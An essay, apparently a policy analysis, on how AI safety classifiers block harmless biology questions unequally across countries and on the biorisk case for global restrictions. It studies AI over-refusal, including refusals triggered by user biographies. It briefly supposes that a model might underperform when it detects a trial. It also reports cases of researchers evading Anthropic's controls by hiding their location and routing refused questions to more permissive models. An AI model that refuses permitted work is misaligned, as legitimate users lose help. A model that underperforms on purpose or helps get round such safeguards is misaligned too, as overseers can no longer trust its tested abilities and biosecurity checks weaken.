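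These models are now out of date, so their refusal rates are not a reliable guide to current ones. The biographies were also artificial, and some were close to caricature. But the experiment showed that a model could refuse a harmless question because of information about the user. Some services now remember details from earlier conversations, so a model can have such information without an inserted biography. A safety classifier that judges only the content of a request would not cause this problem, but the model behind it could still refuse for this reason.

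Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested only English. Some evidence suggests that models can give good medical answers in less widely spoken languages. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with Kenyan clinicians. It also summarizes the Rwandan study, reporting only a small drop in performance in Kinyarwanda, the national language. But that result concerns the quality of answers, and a classifier could still block more harmless questions in Kinyarwanda than in English.

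A student whose question is refused can often turn to a textbook, a teacher or another model. Another model is the easiest choice, but its answer may be worse and the student may not check it. *The Verification Gap*, a survey of medical trainees and professionals in Pakistan, found that AI use was widespread and checking of its output was poor. The survey was exploratory and self-reported, but if students elsewhere behave similarly, a needless refusal could leave some of them with wrong information instead of none.

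### How one rule can burden people unequally

A company can burden some users more than others even if it applies the same rules to everyone. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 25% of harmless questions about dangerous pathogens and 0.5% of other harmless questions. These figures are invented, but some difference is likely, because a company that wants a safety margin will put it where a missed threat would do the most damage.

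Suppose two groups of biologists each ask the model 1,000 harmless questions. In the first group, 2% of the questions concern dangerous pathogens. In the second, which works in a region where several of these pathogens are endemic, 20% do. The table shows the results for each group.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about dangerous pathogens | 20 | 200 |
| Of these, blocked | 5 | 50 |
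| Other questions | 980 | 800 |
| Of these, blocked | 4.9 | 4 |
| Total blocked | 9.9 | 54 |
| Share blocked | about 1% | 5.4% |

The second group loses more than five times as many answers, although the classifier has no information about where users live. Sending it identical questions from both places would show no difference. Lawyers call this effect indirect discrimination or, in the United States, disparate impact. Whether it is unfair depends on whether the rule's purpose is good enough and whether a less burdensome rule would serve that purpose equally well.

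The difference matters more for long tasks. If a project requires 20 questions and each has the same independent chance of being blocked, the first group will meet at least one block in about 18% of projects and the second in about 67%. In practice, questions within a project tend to be on the same subject, so blocks would cluster in some projects. Many of the blocks would fall on projects such as a study of Lassa virus, which would become almost impossible, while other projects would run smoothly.

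Averages can hide these differences between groups. Suppose the company doesn't change how the classifier treats questions about pathogens, but stops it from flagging harmless questions on other subjects. The share of questions blocked would fall from 1% to 0.5% in the first group, but only from 5.4% to 5% in the second. If most users resemble the first group, the company could accurately report a large overall improvement that the second group would barely notice. The 85% fall in Fable 5's biology fallbacks could hide a similar difference.

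The two groups could be two departments in Atlanta, so the calculation supports a complaint about differences between countries only if researchers in some countries ask more about dangerous pathogens. That is plausible where the diseases these pathogens cause are endemic, but a poor country may have few laboratories that study them, and most of its biologists may work on crops or common infections.

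### Whether the losses matter in practice

Fable 5's fallback still gives blocked users some help, and a clinic that received its answers from the fallback model, Opus 5, would probably lose little of the benefit measured in the Kenyan studies. Those studies used GPT-4o, which is much older than Opus 5. But fallback does not help when the weaker model also refuses, as Opus 5.5 did with the question about saponin, or when the company shows only a warning, as OpenAI reportedly did in the forum cases.

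The scientific literature is also still available, but it is harder to use for people who read English slowly or whose universities cannot afford many journals. The forum user who could not get a manuscript proofread needed an editor, and published papers are no substitute for one. Researchers who are not native English speakers probably lose more when a classifier blocks such requests.

A shortage of money, reagents or trained staff may limit a poor laboratory more than restricted access to AI does. A group that cannot buy the enzymes for an experiment gets little immediate value from advice on how to run it. Similarly, in the Kenyan clinic trial, reviewers judged over 90% of a sample of 1,000 red alerts to be mostly or entirely safe and appropriate, yet clinicians followed the advice in full only about a fifth of the time. In the earlier study, clinicians began to act on many more warnings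 only after Penda's managers coached them. More permissive hazard criteria would not have solved the laboratory's shortages or made clinicians follow the advice.

Losing AI assistance can matter even to a laboratory that lacks reagents, because scarcity can make advice more valuable. A rich laboratory that designs an experiment badly can order more reagents and repeat it the following week. A laboratory that can afford only one attempt has more to gain from an adviser who spots the mistake beforehand. The effect of the restriction probably varies with the type of work. A bioinformatician who analyses public data, for example, needs few reagents and would be affected by the restriction immediately.

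These replies suggest that most students and clinicians now lose little to biology restrictions, while researchers who work on dangerous pathogens and have no institutional account lose the most. Such researchers work in rich countries too, so the burden probably depends more on subject and account type than on nationality.

### What a study of losses by country would need

None of these trials, surveys or benchmarks compares how much help with harmless biology people in different countries lose. *BioTIER* records which pathogen each prompt concerns and how skilled the user appears to be, but not the user's country. The Kenyan trials recorded patient outcomes, but they had no group whose AI had stricter biology rules.

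A suitable study would first collect real questions from researchers, clinicians and students in several countries, for example Nigeria, Brazil, Taiwan and the United States. It should recruit people in similar jobs and include those who pay for their own accounts. Biosecurity experts from all these countries would then decide which questions were harmless, without knowing where each came from. If only American experts judged the questions, the study would rely on the same standard that critics want to examine.

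The team would put each harmless question to current models in the original language and in English, using the same type of account. It would record whether the model answered, refused or passed the question to a fallback, and specialists would grade the answers. The team would repeat some questions with different information about the user to test whether the effect that Poole-Dayan and colleagues found still exists. This design would separate three possible causes of a gap between countries: what people ask, the language they use and the information the model has about them. To measure the effect of account rules, the team would also have to record which participants could get verified access.

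If the true rates were 1% and 5.4%, as in the example above, about 250 independent questions from each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The team would need more than that because each participant would contribute several related questions, but far fewer than the 139,000 people that Mateen mentions for patient outcomes.

Finding out whether the blocks matter would be harder. The team could follow participants for some weeks after each block and ask whether they found the answer elsewhere, how long it took and whether they abandoned the work. It could also compare people before and after they received verified access, ideally by having a company choose at random which of its approved applicants to admit first. Everyone in the trial would already have passed the company's checks, so any dangerous knowledge would go only to people who were going to receive it anyway.

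The companies could answer part of the question sooner. Anthropic could compare Fable 5's fallback rates by country before and after the August revision, using a sample of requests that experts had judged harmless. OpenAI already reserves the right to study how people use its free academic accounts and says it will publish any findings only in aggregate. Those findings could include the share of biology requests that OpenAI blocked in each country.

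## Whether digital colonialism describes the situation

People who call the restrictions digital colonialism are making the six-step objection and also claiming that US companies relate to users abroad roughly as colonial powers related to the people they ruled. The main writers on the subject base that comparison on different features of colonial rule, some of which fit biology restrictions much better than others.

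### Four versions of the charge

Michael Kwet bases the comparison on ownership. In *Digital colonialism*, Kwet (2019) used South Africa as a case study and attributed the power of US companies to their control of software, hardware and network connectivity. His later essay of the same title defines the term as the use of digital technology to dominate another nation or territory politically, economically and socially. Kwet points out that open-source licences let people study and change the software they use, but that this freedom means little once the software runs on a company's own computers. Hosted chatbots run this way, so even a skilled programmer in Nairobi cannot remove their safety classifiers.

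In *Making data colonialism liveable*, Couldry and Mejias (2019) treat taking as the central feature of data colonialism, and they say they do not mean "colonialism" as a metaphor. They argue that historic colonialism dispossessed people of resources and made this seem normal, and that companies now do the same with data about people's lives. The companies they name include Alibaba and Tencent as well as Amazon and Microsoft. On their account, someone in Ohio can be dispossessed as easily as someone in Lagos.

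Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist from Ethiopia, is more concerned with the assumptions built into imported systems. Birhane (2020), in *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa*, gives the example of mammograms, which rich countries use to find breast cancer early. She cites research that found examination by hand serves women better in sub-Saharan Africa, where patients are younger, arrive with more advanced disease and have fewer treatments available. She adds that imports hold back local products, and cites an estimate that Nigeria imports 90% of its software. She objects to a business model in which a few monopolies impose their values and stifle alternatives, not to Western AI as such.

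The version closest to hazard criteria is in *Decolonial AI*, by Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020), two of whom worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. They use the term *coloniality*, borrowed from the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano and others, for patterns of power that outlast colonial rule. They describe powerful states and companies as "metropoles" that set norms for a "periphery", including when AI rules are made. In 2019, for instance, India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign the Osaka Track, a G20 declaration on data flows, because they did not see their interests represented in it. Mohamed and colleagues also warn that dividing the world into metropole and periphery can reduce people's lives to crude opposites such as "North and South".

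### What critics have written about AI safety rules

Writers in 2025 and 2026 have often applied these ideas to AI safety, but hardly ever to models' refusals of biology requests. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) comes close in its language, arguing that security rules led by institutions in the Global North mean "enforced technological underdevelopment" for the South. But it criticizes limits on computing power, which affect who can build a model, not what a model will answer.

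*The Algorithmic Unconscious* (2026) argues that safety training presents particular, often Western, norms as universal standards of safety. Its examples concern insults and aggression, and what counts as an insult varies a great deal between cultures. The argument applies only partly to biology. A virus that kills people in Boston will also kill them in Accra, so cultures and countries cannot reasonably disagree about whether it is dangerous, but they may reasonably differ on how much risk to accept in exchange for research.

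The most detailed test of filters is in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), which ran four training-data filters and three safety classifiers on English web sentences that mentioned people's gender or region of origin. Meta's Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of the sentences that mentioned Central Americans, compared with 26.2% for other regions. Qwen3Guard, from the Chinese company Alibaba, flagged 98.7%. In a smaller sample, two annotators would have kept about nine in ten of the flagged sentences.

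That may be weaker evidence of discrimination than it appears. A simple list of sexual vocabulary also flagged 99.3% of the Central American sentences, so the sexual words in them may explain more of the result than the nationality does. The filters also targeted hate speech and sexual content, so the audit cannot show how a biology classifier treats Central American scientists. It does suggest that the fault is not limited to American companies.

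*Whose Safety?* (2026) criticizes safety rules on different grounds, arguing that the field treats catastrophic misuse as "safety" and racism as a lesser matter of "ethics". Someone persuaded by this would want companies to take more kinds of harm seriously, but not necessarily to loosen the rules on biology. *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax* (2026) cites Couldry and Mejias, Birhane, and Mohamed and colleagues to explain why unequal access to models is likely to persist, but explicitly takes no position on the moral claim about colonialism.

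### The strongest argument about biology

A critic could combine the four versions into one argument. Scientists in poorer countries need a resource that foreign companies control, and those companies set the terms of use without consulting them. Most of the benefits stay in the companies' own country, and in writing the rules, the companies give little weight to what people elsewhere know and need. Colonial rule had all of these features, so the critic could conclude that an arrangement that shares them should be called colonial.

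The claim that foreigners control a needed resource is partly true. In *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity*, presented at a conference in Addis Ababa, Gorsky (2026) reported that Africa has 18% of the world's people but under 1% of its data-centre capacity, so few institutions there could run a leading model themselves. In TechCentral's *The US just showed it can switch off our AI*, the South African developer Dewald van Staden cites estimates that American laboratories handle 90% of AI web traffic but only 35% of the traffic from software that connects to models directly. If those figures are right, developers have found alternatives that ordinary users have not. The comparison of answers about saponin suggested that biologists, too, can probably get routine help elsewhere.

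The best-supported claim is that companies make the rules without involving the people who live under them. In *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) found that African views had little influence on the emerging rules for AI safety. Anthropic and OpenAI give no foreign government or scientific body a formal role in writing hazard criteria. However, African governments have not always had a position to put forward. Only 26.8% of the African states that Segun and colleagues considered showed any concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI.

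It is harder to establish whether the benefits stay at the centre. OpenAI's access rules for GPT-Rosalind favour American universities. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) states that the computing power, data, automated laboratories and staff needed for AI-assisted science are concentrated in wealthy countries and a few companies. An institute in Boston could therefore turn the same answer from a model into a drug sooner than one in Kampala, then sell the drug in Uganda. Indonesia feared a similar outcome when it stopped sharing its flu viruses. But Anthropic has offered free seats to scientists worldwide, and everyone benefits if a restriction prevents a pandemic. Counting the institutions with verified access in each country would help establish how unequal the benefits are.

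The evidence that the rules discount local knowledge is mostly indirect. In *Insidious by Design* (2026), McKenna and Tshuma, two researchers at South African universities, asked ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot about "development" and found Western assumptions in the answers. Their study was small and did not examine refusals. In biology, the clearest case is the DNA model Evo 2, whose training data contains no cassava viruses. Birhane mentions a Kenyan team that built a model to diagnose cassava disease early, so at least some African scientists want AI for this crop.

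The Evo 2 team probably chose a convenient category and did not consider African farming. A decolonial critic would answer that local priorities usually get overlooked this way, because nobody making the decision has a reason to raise them. *Alignment Debt* (2025) describes a related problem in which designers assume Western conditions and users elsewhere have to do the work of making the system usable. A researcher who must translate a blocked question into English, reword it and try a second model is doing that kind of work.

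Even where these features are present, the comparison requires a link with colonial history, and these cases fit that history badly. The researcher whose saponin question Claude refused worked with a colleague in Birmingham, in the country that once ruled the world's largest empire. Taiwan was a colony of Japan, not the United States. A scientist in the Philippines, which the United States did rule, would be a better example, but no evidence suggests that classifiers treat Filipinos differently from Britons. Mohamed and colleagues' looser idea of coloniality describes reasonably well who writes the rules, but the evidence does not support the stronger claim that the restrictions themselves are a form of colonial rule.

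### Four other descriptions

Van Staden's experience in June 2026 is an example of *dependence on a supplier*. He had 275 software agents working for his clients, with new ones running on Fable 5, and found on a Sunday morning that they had stopped working after Anthropic shut off the model. He would have lost the same work if Anthropic had gone bankrupt. Dependence makes a customer vulnerable even if the supplier does nothing wrong. The usual remedy is a second supplier, but Yasmine Abdillahi, in the Atlantic Council's *When the plug gets pulled*, warns that African institutions that turn to Chinese models would be choosing between two foreign dependencies. She also doubts that local data centres would fully protect them, because American export controls apply to the company and the technology wherever the servers are.

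The *Brussels effect* is the legal scholar Anu Bradford's name for the way European Union rules spread through markets, without the need for treaties or conquest. A company that wants European customers must meet European standards. If making a separate product for each region would cost more, the company applies the same standard everywhere. Other governments may then copy the law. Couldry and Mejias report that legislators in Brazil and Britain did this with the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation.

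Hazard criteria spread abroad in a similar way, since one classifier for everyone is cheaper than many. But the Brussels effect concerns public law, and Anthropic mostly set its own rules for Fable 5. The term would fit if a company tightened its classifier worldwide, or filtered its training data, to satisfy the EU's Code of Practice. Rules that spread this way can also be called colonial. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) cites an article whose title describes the GDPR as "data imperialism" in Africa.

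*Epistemic injustice*, a term from the philosopher Miranda Fricker's 2007 book of that name, means a wrong done to someone as a person who knows things. In one form, a listener takes a speaker's word less seriously than they should because of prejudice. In the other, people cannot understand their own experience or explain it to others because their group had no part in forming the concepts their society shares.

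If OpenAI's reviewers doubted a virologist's credentials because they thought little of Taiwanese universities, that would be an injustice of the first form. But a classifier that blocks the same words from everyone does not judge anyone's credibility, and the gap in OpenAI's academic route could come from administrative convenience. The second form is somewhat closer, because a person who writes rules in San Francisco may have no category for routine work on plague in Madagascar. However, Fricker had in mind people who struggle to understand their own situation, and microbiologists in Madagascar understand theirs. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) borrows a better-fitting idea from the philosopher Iris Marion Young, who used "cultural imperialism" for a dominant group's power to make its own experience the norm for everyone.

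The political theorist Philip Pettit's concept of domination fits the situation best. *Republicanism* (1997) defines *domination* as exposure to another's power to interfere at will. A slave with a kind master is still dominated, because the master could change his mind at any time and would answer to nobody. On this view, Anthropic did not end users' problem by loosening Fable 5's classifier, because the company can tighten it again without asking them.

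Pettit thinks withholding help can count as interference. His example is a pharmacist who refuses, without good reason, to sell a medicine that a customer urgently needs. A biology restriction differs because the company claims a good reason and many users can turn to another provider. Domination is therefore a matter of degree, and is worst for people who need the hardest kinds of help and cannot get it elsewhere. Pettit also distinguishes domination by private parties from domination by the state. The companies' hazard criteria fall under the first, and the government order that shut foreigners out of Fable 5 falls under the second.

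### Objections to the charge of colonialism

The most common reply is that companies block Americans too. This is a serious problem for Kwet, who describes one nation dominating another, but not for Couldry and Mejias, who think that companies colonise people everywhere. A defender of Kwet could answer that empires have often excluded their own people as well, since most British adults could not vote while Britain was acquiring much of its empire. A stronger answer is that the exceptions, such as OpenAI's academic plan, favour Americans. In cybersecurity, *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) names Dragos and Cisco among the US firms that kept access to Mythos in June when the EU's cybersecurity agency did not.

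Abdillahi describes a precedent from the 1990s, when the US government classed strong encryption as a munition and American companies sold deliberately weakened versions of their security software abroad. By contrast, Fable 5's biology classifier gives an American with an ordinary account the same fallback as a Kenyan. The colonial description would become much more convincing if companies began to give every American the full model and foreigners a weaker one.

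Another objection is that colonial powers took things, whereas a refusal takes nothing. Couldry and Mejias define colonialism by appropriation, so by their definition a refusal cannot be colonial, although the company may still store the question. But colonial powers also withheld things. In 1750 the British Parliament banned new steel furnaces in its American colonies for commercial reasons. The ban took no iron from the colonists but kept them buying steel from Britain. Anthropic gains nothing obvious when a blocked scientist switches to DeepSeek, so the comparison would need evidence that a company restricts biology to protect its own or its customers' business.

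A defender of the restrictions can also argue that a pandemic would do most harm where hospitals are weakest. Segun and colleagues make a similar point about AI risks in general, saying they could be more severe in Africa because of existing vulnerabilities. If so, the restrictions protect the people critics say they harm. But colonial administrators also defended some of their rules, such as quarantines, by the good they did, and a critic can agree that a rule is good while still objecting to who made it.

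A stronger objection to the term "digital colonialism" is that users can choose another product, whereas colonial subjects could not choose another government. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a survey of 375 AI tools for biology in which only 3% had any safeguards, so most restrictions on general chatbots do not affect specialized tools. But a protein-design tool cannot explain a failed experiment to a student, and running one takes expertise. Users with the least training have the fewest real alternatives, which supports a complaint about dependence more than one about colonialism.

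Finally, people in the Global South may want stricter rules. Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *AfriGuard*, built a dataset to help models recognize and refuse harmful requests in ten African languages, including Amharic, Hausa and Swahili. They found that models often failed to help with harmful requests only because their replies were too garbled to be useful, not because they recognized the harm. The team adapted some of its categories from OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies because it found them useful, and combined them with a framework for African AI policy and advice from two experts on AI governance in Africa. But some models' safeguards stopped the team from generating realistic examples of sensitive local situations, so it used Grok 3, another American model.

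Azime and colleagues are researchers and do not speak for governments, and their project covers harm in general, not biology specifically. But others in the regions concerned also want more protection without foreign control. Segun and colleagues describe American and Chinese activity in Africa as "something of a digital land grab", and in the same paper call for an African AI Safety Institute. Gorsky calls Mythos access "a sovereign decision made by a private United States company", yet advises African states to adopt existing European safety frameworks because writing their own would take too long.

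Opinion in Latin America and Asia is divided as well. Kwet quotes Giselle Ferreira and colleagues, who found a "striking" resemblance between his account of South African schools and what US technology companies were doing in Brazil. Brazilian legislators nevertheless took a European law as their model for data protection. India refused the Osaka Track a year after accepting the Australia Group's export controls. In each case the country could choose whether to take part, but nobody offers it a choice about the hazard criteria of an American chatbot.

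### Two imaginary companies

Two invented cases help separate how much a company restricts from who controls the restrictions. Suppose two companies each run their models on their own servers in California. The first asks scientists, doctors and officials in forty countries about its biology rules, weighs their evidence fairly, publishes its reasons and keeps the same rules. The second consults nobody and blocks nothing.

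| Description | Consults widely, keeps the same rules | Consults nobody, blocks nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Digital colonialism, in Kwet's sense | As strong as before, because ownership has not changed | Equally strong, for the same reason |
| Dependence on a supplier | Yes | Yes |
| Brussels effect | Only if a public law led to the rules | No |
| Epistemic injustice | Mostly removed | Not towards users, but possible towards people whose warnings it dismissed |
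| Domination | Yes, if the company is free to ignore the advice | Yes, although users lose nothing at present |

If the company that consults can ignore everything it hears, it still dominates its users, though considerately. If the forty countries could force it to justify or change a rule, little would remain except its users' dependence on it, and a scientist who still disliked the rule would be like anyone else who had lost a fair argument.

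A company that blocks nothing resembles Pettit's kind master, because its users can ask whatever they like only for as long as the company allows it. It also imposes a risk on people who never use the model, including people in countries that could not cope with an outbreak. Mohamed and colleagues discuss "ethics dumping", in which companies export harmful practices to places with weaker protection. Removing safeguards only in countries too weak to object would be closer to colonial practice than using a classifier that blocks everyone's questions about viruses.

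## The case for one worldwide restriction

The best argument for having the same biology restrictions in every country is that a virus engineered in one country could infect people in many others, including people who may never use an AI model. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) gives this as one reason the company focuses on biology, since many other weapons do most of their damage near the target.

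Attackers can also choose which AI service to use. If nine of ten equally capable services refuse to help with a weapon and the tenth agrees, anyone who finds the tenth can get help. The other nine refusals then do little to prevent an attack, and the risk to everyone depends largely on the most permissive service. A government that let its companies drop their safeguards might speed up research at home, but people elsewhere would face most of the danger. Economists call this an externality, a harm to people who had no part in the decision.

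### Two invented calculations

The numbers in this example are invented and the units are arbitrary. Suppose a country loosens its rules, and its own scientists and companies gain 5 units. Loosening also adds 100 units of expected harm worldwide (the size of a possible outbreak multiplied by its probability), of which the country bears only 1. The country has a net gain of 4 units, while the world as a whole has a net loss of 95.

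Suppose instead that a country tightens its rules for users at home and abroad. The tighter rules prevent 20 units of expected harm, 5 of them in that country. They also reduce the benefits to its own researchers by 2 units and to researchers elsewhere by 40. On balance, the country gains 3 units, while the world as a whole loses 22.

| | Loosening | Tightening |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding country: research gained or lost | +5 | −2 |
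| Deciding country: change from outbreak risk | −1 | +5 |
| **Deciding country: total** | **+4** | **+3** |
| Other countries: research gained or lost | 0 | −40 |
| Other countries: change from outbreak risk | −99 | +15 |
| **Other countries: total** | **−99** | **−25** |
| **World: total** | **−95** | **−22** |

In both cases the country makes a bad decision because it counts only its own gains and losses. Anyone who uses this argument against a government that carelessly loosens its rules must also accept it against a government or company that carelessly tightens them for everybody.

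The results depend on how large the risk is. The world would gain from loosening if it added less than 5 units of expected harm, and from tightening if it avoided more than 42. Nobody has real figures for the table, but researchers have tried to measure how much AI helps people with the relevant work.

### What the trials found

Anthropic has made the strongest claims. Besides its claim about Fable 5's unique capabilities, it treats the later Mythos 5.1 as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. It judges that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the specialists needed to make a novel one. Outside critics agreed with the judgment about novel weapons but objected that it relied on the subjective views of possibly fewer than ten experts. They also estimated that the human participants in one test had two to ten times the model's resources,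 so the test may have understated the model's ability.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) explains the restrictions on Fable 5 more cautiously. Tests had clearly shown that the company's 2025 models could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but Anthropic says the evidence is no longer certain for current models. The company is restricting Fable 5 because it cannot rule out the danger, which is a weaker basis than having demonstrated it.

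In Anthropic's 2025 trials, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Biodefence experts scored the plans much higher when participants had Claude Opus 4 without safeguards than when they had only the internet. However, writing a good plan is much easier than carrying it out. When Anthropic tested basic laboratory work in 2024, it found no sign that Claude helped, but only eight people took part.

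*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston who had little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and leading AI models without safety classifiers, and the other 76 access to the internet alone. For eight weeks, the participants worked without instruction on tasks that resembled steps in making a virus, using a virus that is common in gene therapy.

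Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the other group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The AI group did better at growing human cells, with 68.8% succeeding compared with 55.3%, and usually got further on tasks that people didn't finish. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI reduced the chance of success, to 2.6.

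The trial was too small to settle the question. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. Fewer did, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants also didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which would make a real project harder. But the models are now more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

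Some of the participants' difficulties may disappear as models become more accurate. Trial co-author Joe Torres says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models often produced answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". A later analysis of the participants' conversations by SecureBio, a US biosecurity non-profit, and the research organization RAND also found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Greater accuracy might not remove the need for practice and demonstration, since both groups of participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

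AI helps novices much more with work they can do on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports a trial with eight sets of computer-based tasks, in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Nearly 90% of the participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. But novices also use AI badly. On the virology troubleshooting test that Claude passed, novices with AI scored 28%, while recent models on their own scored 55% to 61%. The paper suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers.

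Newer trials have not made the evidence clearer. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a randomized trial in which 527 teams played attackers and experts judged the results without knowing which teams had AI. Overall uplift was below the study's threshold for concern, and biology was the least worrying area studied. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a much smaller trial of whether a new model gives novices more help with planning than Kimi K3 does. It covered a single pathogen and found no statistically significant difference. It is sensible to compare a model with a rival that people can already use, rather than with the internet, because restricting one model cannot prevent help that another gives.

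*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) summarizes the evidence as showing that AI helps people a lot with information, but that its help in carrying out a whole attack is small and uncertain. It adds that a model may detect that it is in a trial and perform worse than it could, in which case the trial would understate the risk.

Even accurate measurements of uplift would not directly give the probability of an outbreak. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a repeat of the trial by Hong and colleagues found that AI multiplied success by five. This is only a judgment, but it is reasonable to expect risk to rise more slowly than skill, since most people who acquire the skill have no wish to kill anyone.

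A small probability of harm can justify a restriction if the harm is great enough. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an outbreak would kill 10 million people and that loosening a rule raised the chance of one by 1 in 10,000 each year. Loosening the rule would then add 1,000 expected deaths a year. A restriction that prevented those deaths would be worthwhile if it only inconvenienced students, but it would do more harm than good if it delayed medicines that would have saved 2,000 lives a year.

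### The researchers Anthropic blocked

Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report describes five cases in which researchers used Claude for biology that worried the company. These cases are the best real-world evidence that users move to the most permissive service.

In one case, a platform served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. Its operators routed requests through computers in the United States to hide their origin. One request was for help with a grant application for research that would alter the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus to change how it spreads and evades immunity. The research was planned for a military institute. Anthropic's classifier blocked the request, and the company banned the accounts in May 2026. The operators regained access within days. They later changed the platform so that biology questions Claude would refuse went to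 other companies' more permissive models.

A researcher in another unsupported region spent several weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The classifier blocked this work on Anthropic's stronger models, so the researcher used Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, whose help the company describes as mainly clerical. This suggests that a restriction can have some effect even when other services exist, because not everyone will look for the best alternative.

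The classifiers did not stop the other three cases. In one, someone used Opus 5 to draft a grant application on relatives of the smallpox virus in about an hour. In the other two, researchers worked on venoms and toxins, largely for medical purposes, and mostly met no restrictions. Anthropic says it designed the classifier to keep novices from obtaining known weapons, and that it can safely offer its most advanced biology capabilities only through verified access.

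Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists meant harm. It presents the cases as evidence of sensitive research by groups that are linked to states of concern to it and that routinely evade its controls, "not of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude". In 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

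Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's account, because the company withheld the names of the researchers, their institutions and their countries. It says that identifying the researchers could expose them to harm. That is a good reason, but it means nobody can hear their side. Whether their work counts as misuse also depends on whose standard applies. The bird flu project sounds similar to the ferret experiments that the US government once funded but would probably not fund now. In the toxin cases, the rule the researchers broke was Anthropic's ban on users in unsupported regions, which applies whatever the user is studying.

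The report supports both sides of the dispute. It shows that resellers already sell access across borders, so a looser rule in one place would probably give people elsewhere looser access too. It also shows a US company deciding on its own which foreign research is too dangerous to help.

### Whether the risk is overstated

Biological attacks are very rare. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the biosecurity researcher David Manheim says people should first ask why there is so little terrorism. Most people do not want to commit it, and those who do rarely have the expertise to make a biological weapon. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, fears that AI will supply that expertise. Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety, a US research group, says in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) that a bioweapon incident affecting a whole society could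 happen within a year.

The same article reports University of Cambridge research on Boko Haram, an armed group that operates mainly in Nigeria. Its militants had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek for purposes that included designing explosive devices. Although the case involves explosives rather than pathogens, it shows that violent groups try several companies' products, and that the people harmed by lax rules may live outside the United States.

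Other critics emphasize the practical difficulties. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told the Hindustan Times that making a deadly agent is much harder than putting genetic material into cells and hoping for a virus. The low completion rates in the trial by Hong and colleagues fit this view. Chan and colleagues cite an opposing analysis, according to which people overstate the importance of hands-on experience and current models can give accurate guidance even on difficult steps. In Anthropic's small 2024 trial, even the people without Claude did surprisingly well, which also casts doubt on how much of a barrier the practical difficulties are, although the tasks were basic.

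An anonymous biologist makes the broadest attack in *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, an essay from the time of the June suspension. The biologist argues that Anthropic has given no sound empirical reason to think its models make mass murder easier than other technologies do, and that outsiders cannot inspect the tests it relies on. To judge the company's competence, the biologist examined one of its biology benchmarks that outsiders can inspect, and within an hour found several questions that appeared to contain mistakes, including one that asked about a human organ but supplied mouse genes. Mechanize, which sponsored the essay, builds tests and training tasks for AI companies.

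Errors in a general benchmark do not show that the secret biosecurity tests are wrong, as the biologist partly concedes. The objection that outsiders cannot inspect the tests is stronger. Publishing them in full could spread dangerous information, but Anthropic could let independent experts examine them in confidence. The demand for empirical proof is less convincing, because although a government can wait for evidence of injuries before acting on most products, the first clear evidence of a successful attack with an engineered virus might be a pandemic.

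The biologist also argues that Chinese models will catch up, and that US regulation would therefore delay access to the most advanced capabilities by less than a year. Even a short delay could be useful if governments used it to prepare vaccines and improve detection. But if the biologist is right about the delay, restrictions by US companies alone cannot provide lasting protection, and a worldwide rule would need Chinese companies to follow it.

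### Screening DNA orders instead

Another response is to leave AI models relatively open and control a later step. Turning a computer design into a living virus normally requires physical DNA, which many laboratories order from specialist companies. These companies can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. These checks work whichever AI model the customer used, and even if they used none.

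Screening would also hinder most users who complain about AI restrictions less than those restrictions do. The virologist's question about acidity and the one about saponin didn't involve ordering dangerous DNA, so a screening company would have had no reason to interfere.

In the invented calculation about tightening, suppose screening stopped 90% of the attacks that the tighter AI rule would otherwise have prevented. The rule would then avoid only 2 units of expected harm instead of 20, but researchers would still lose 42 units. Even the country that made the rule would be worse off, because its share of the benefit would fall from 5 units to 0.5, and its own researchers would still lose 2.

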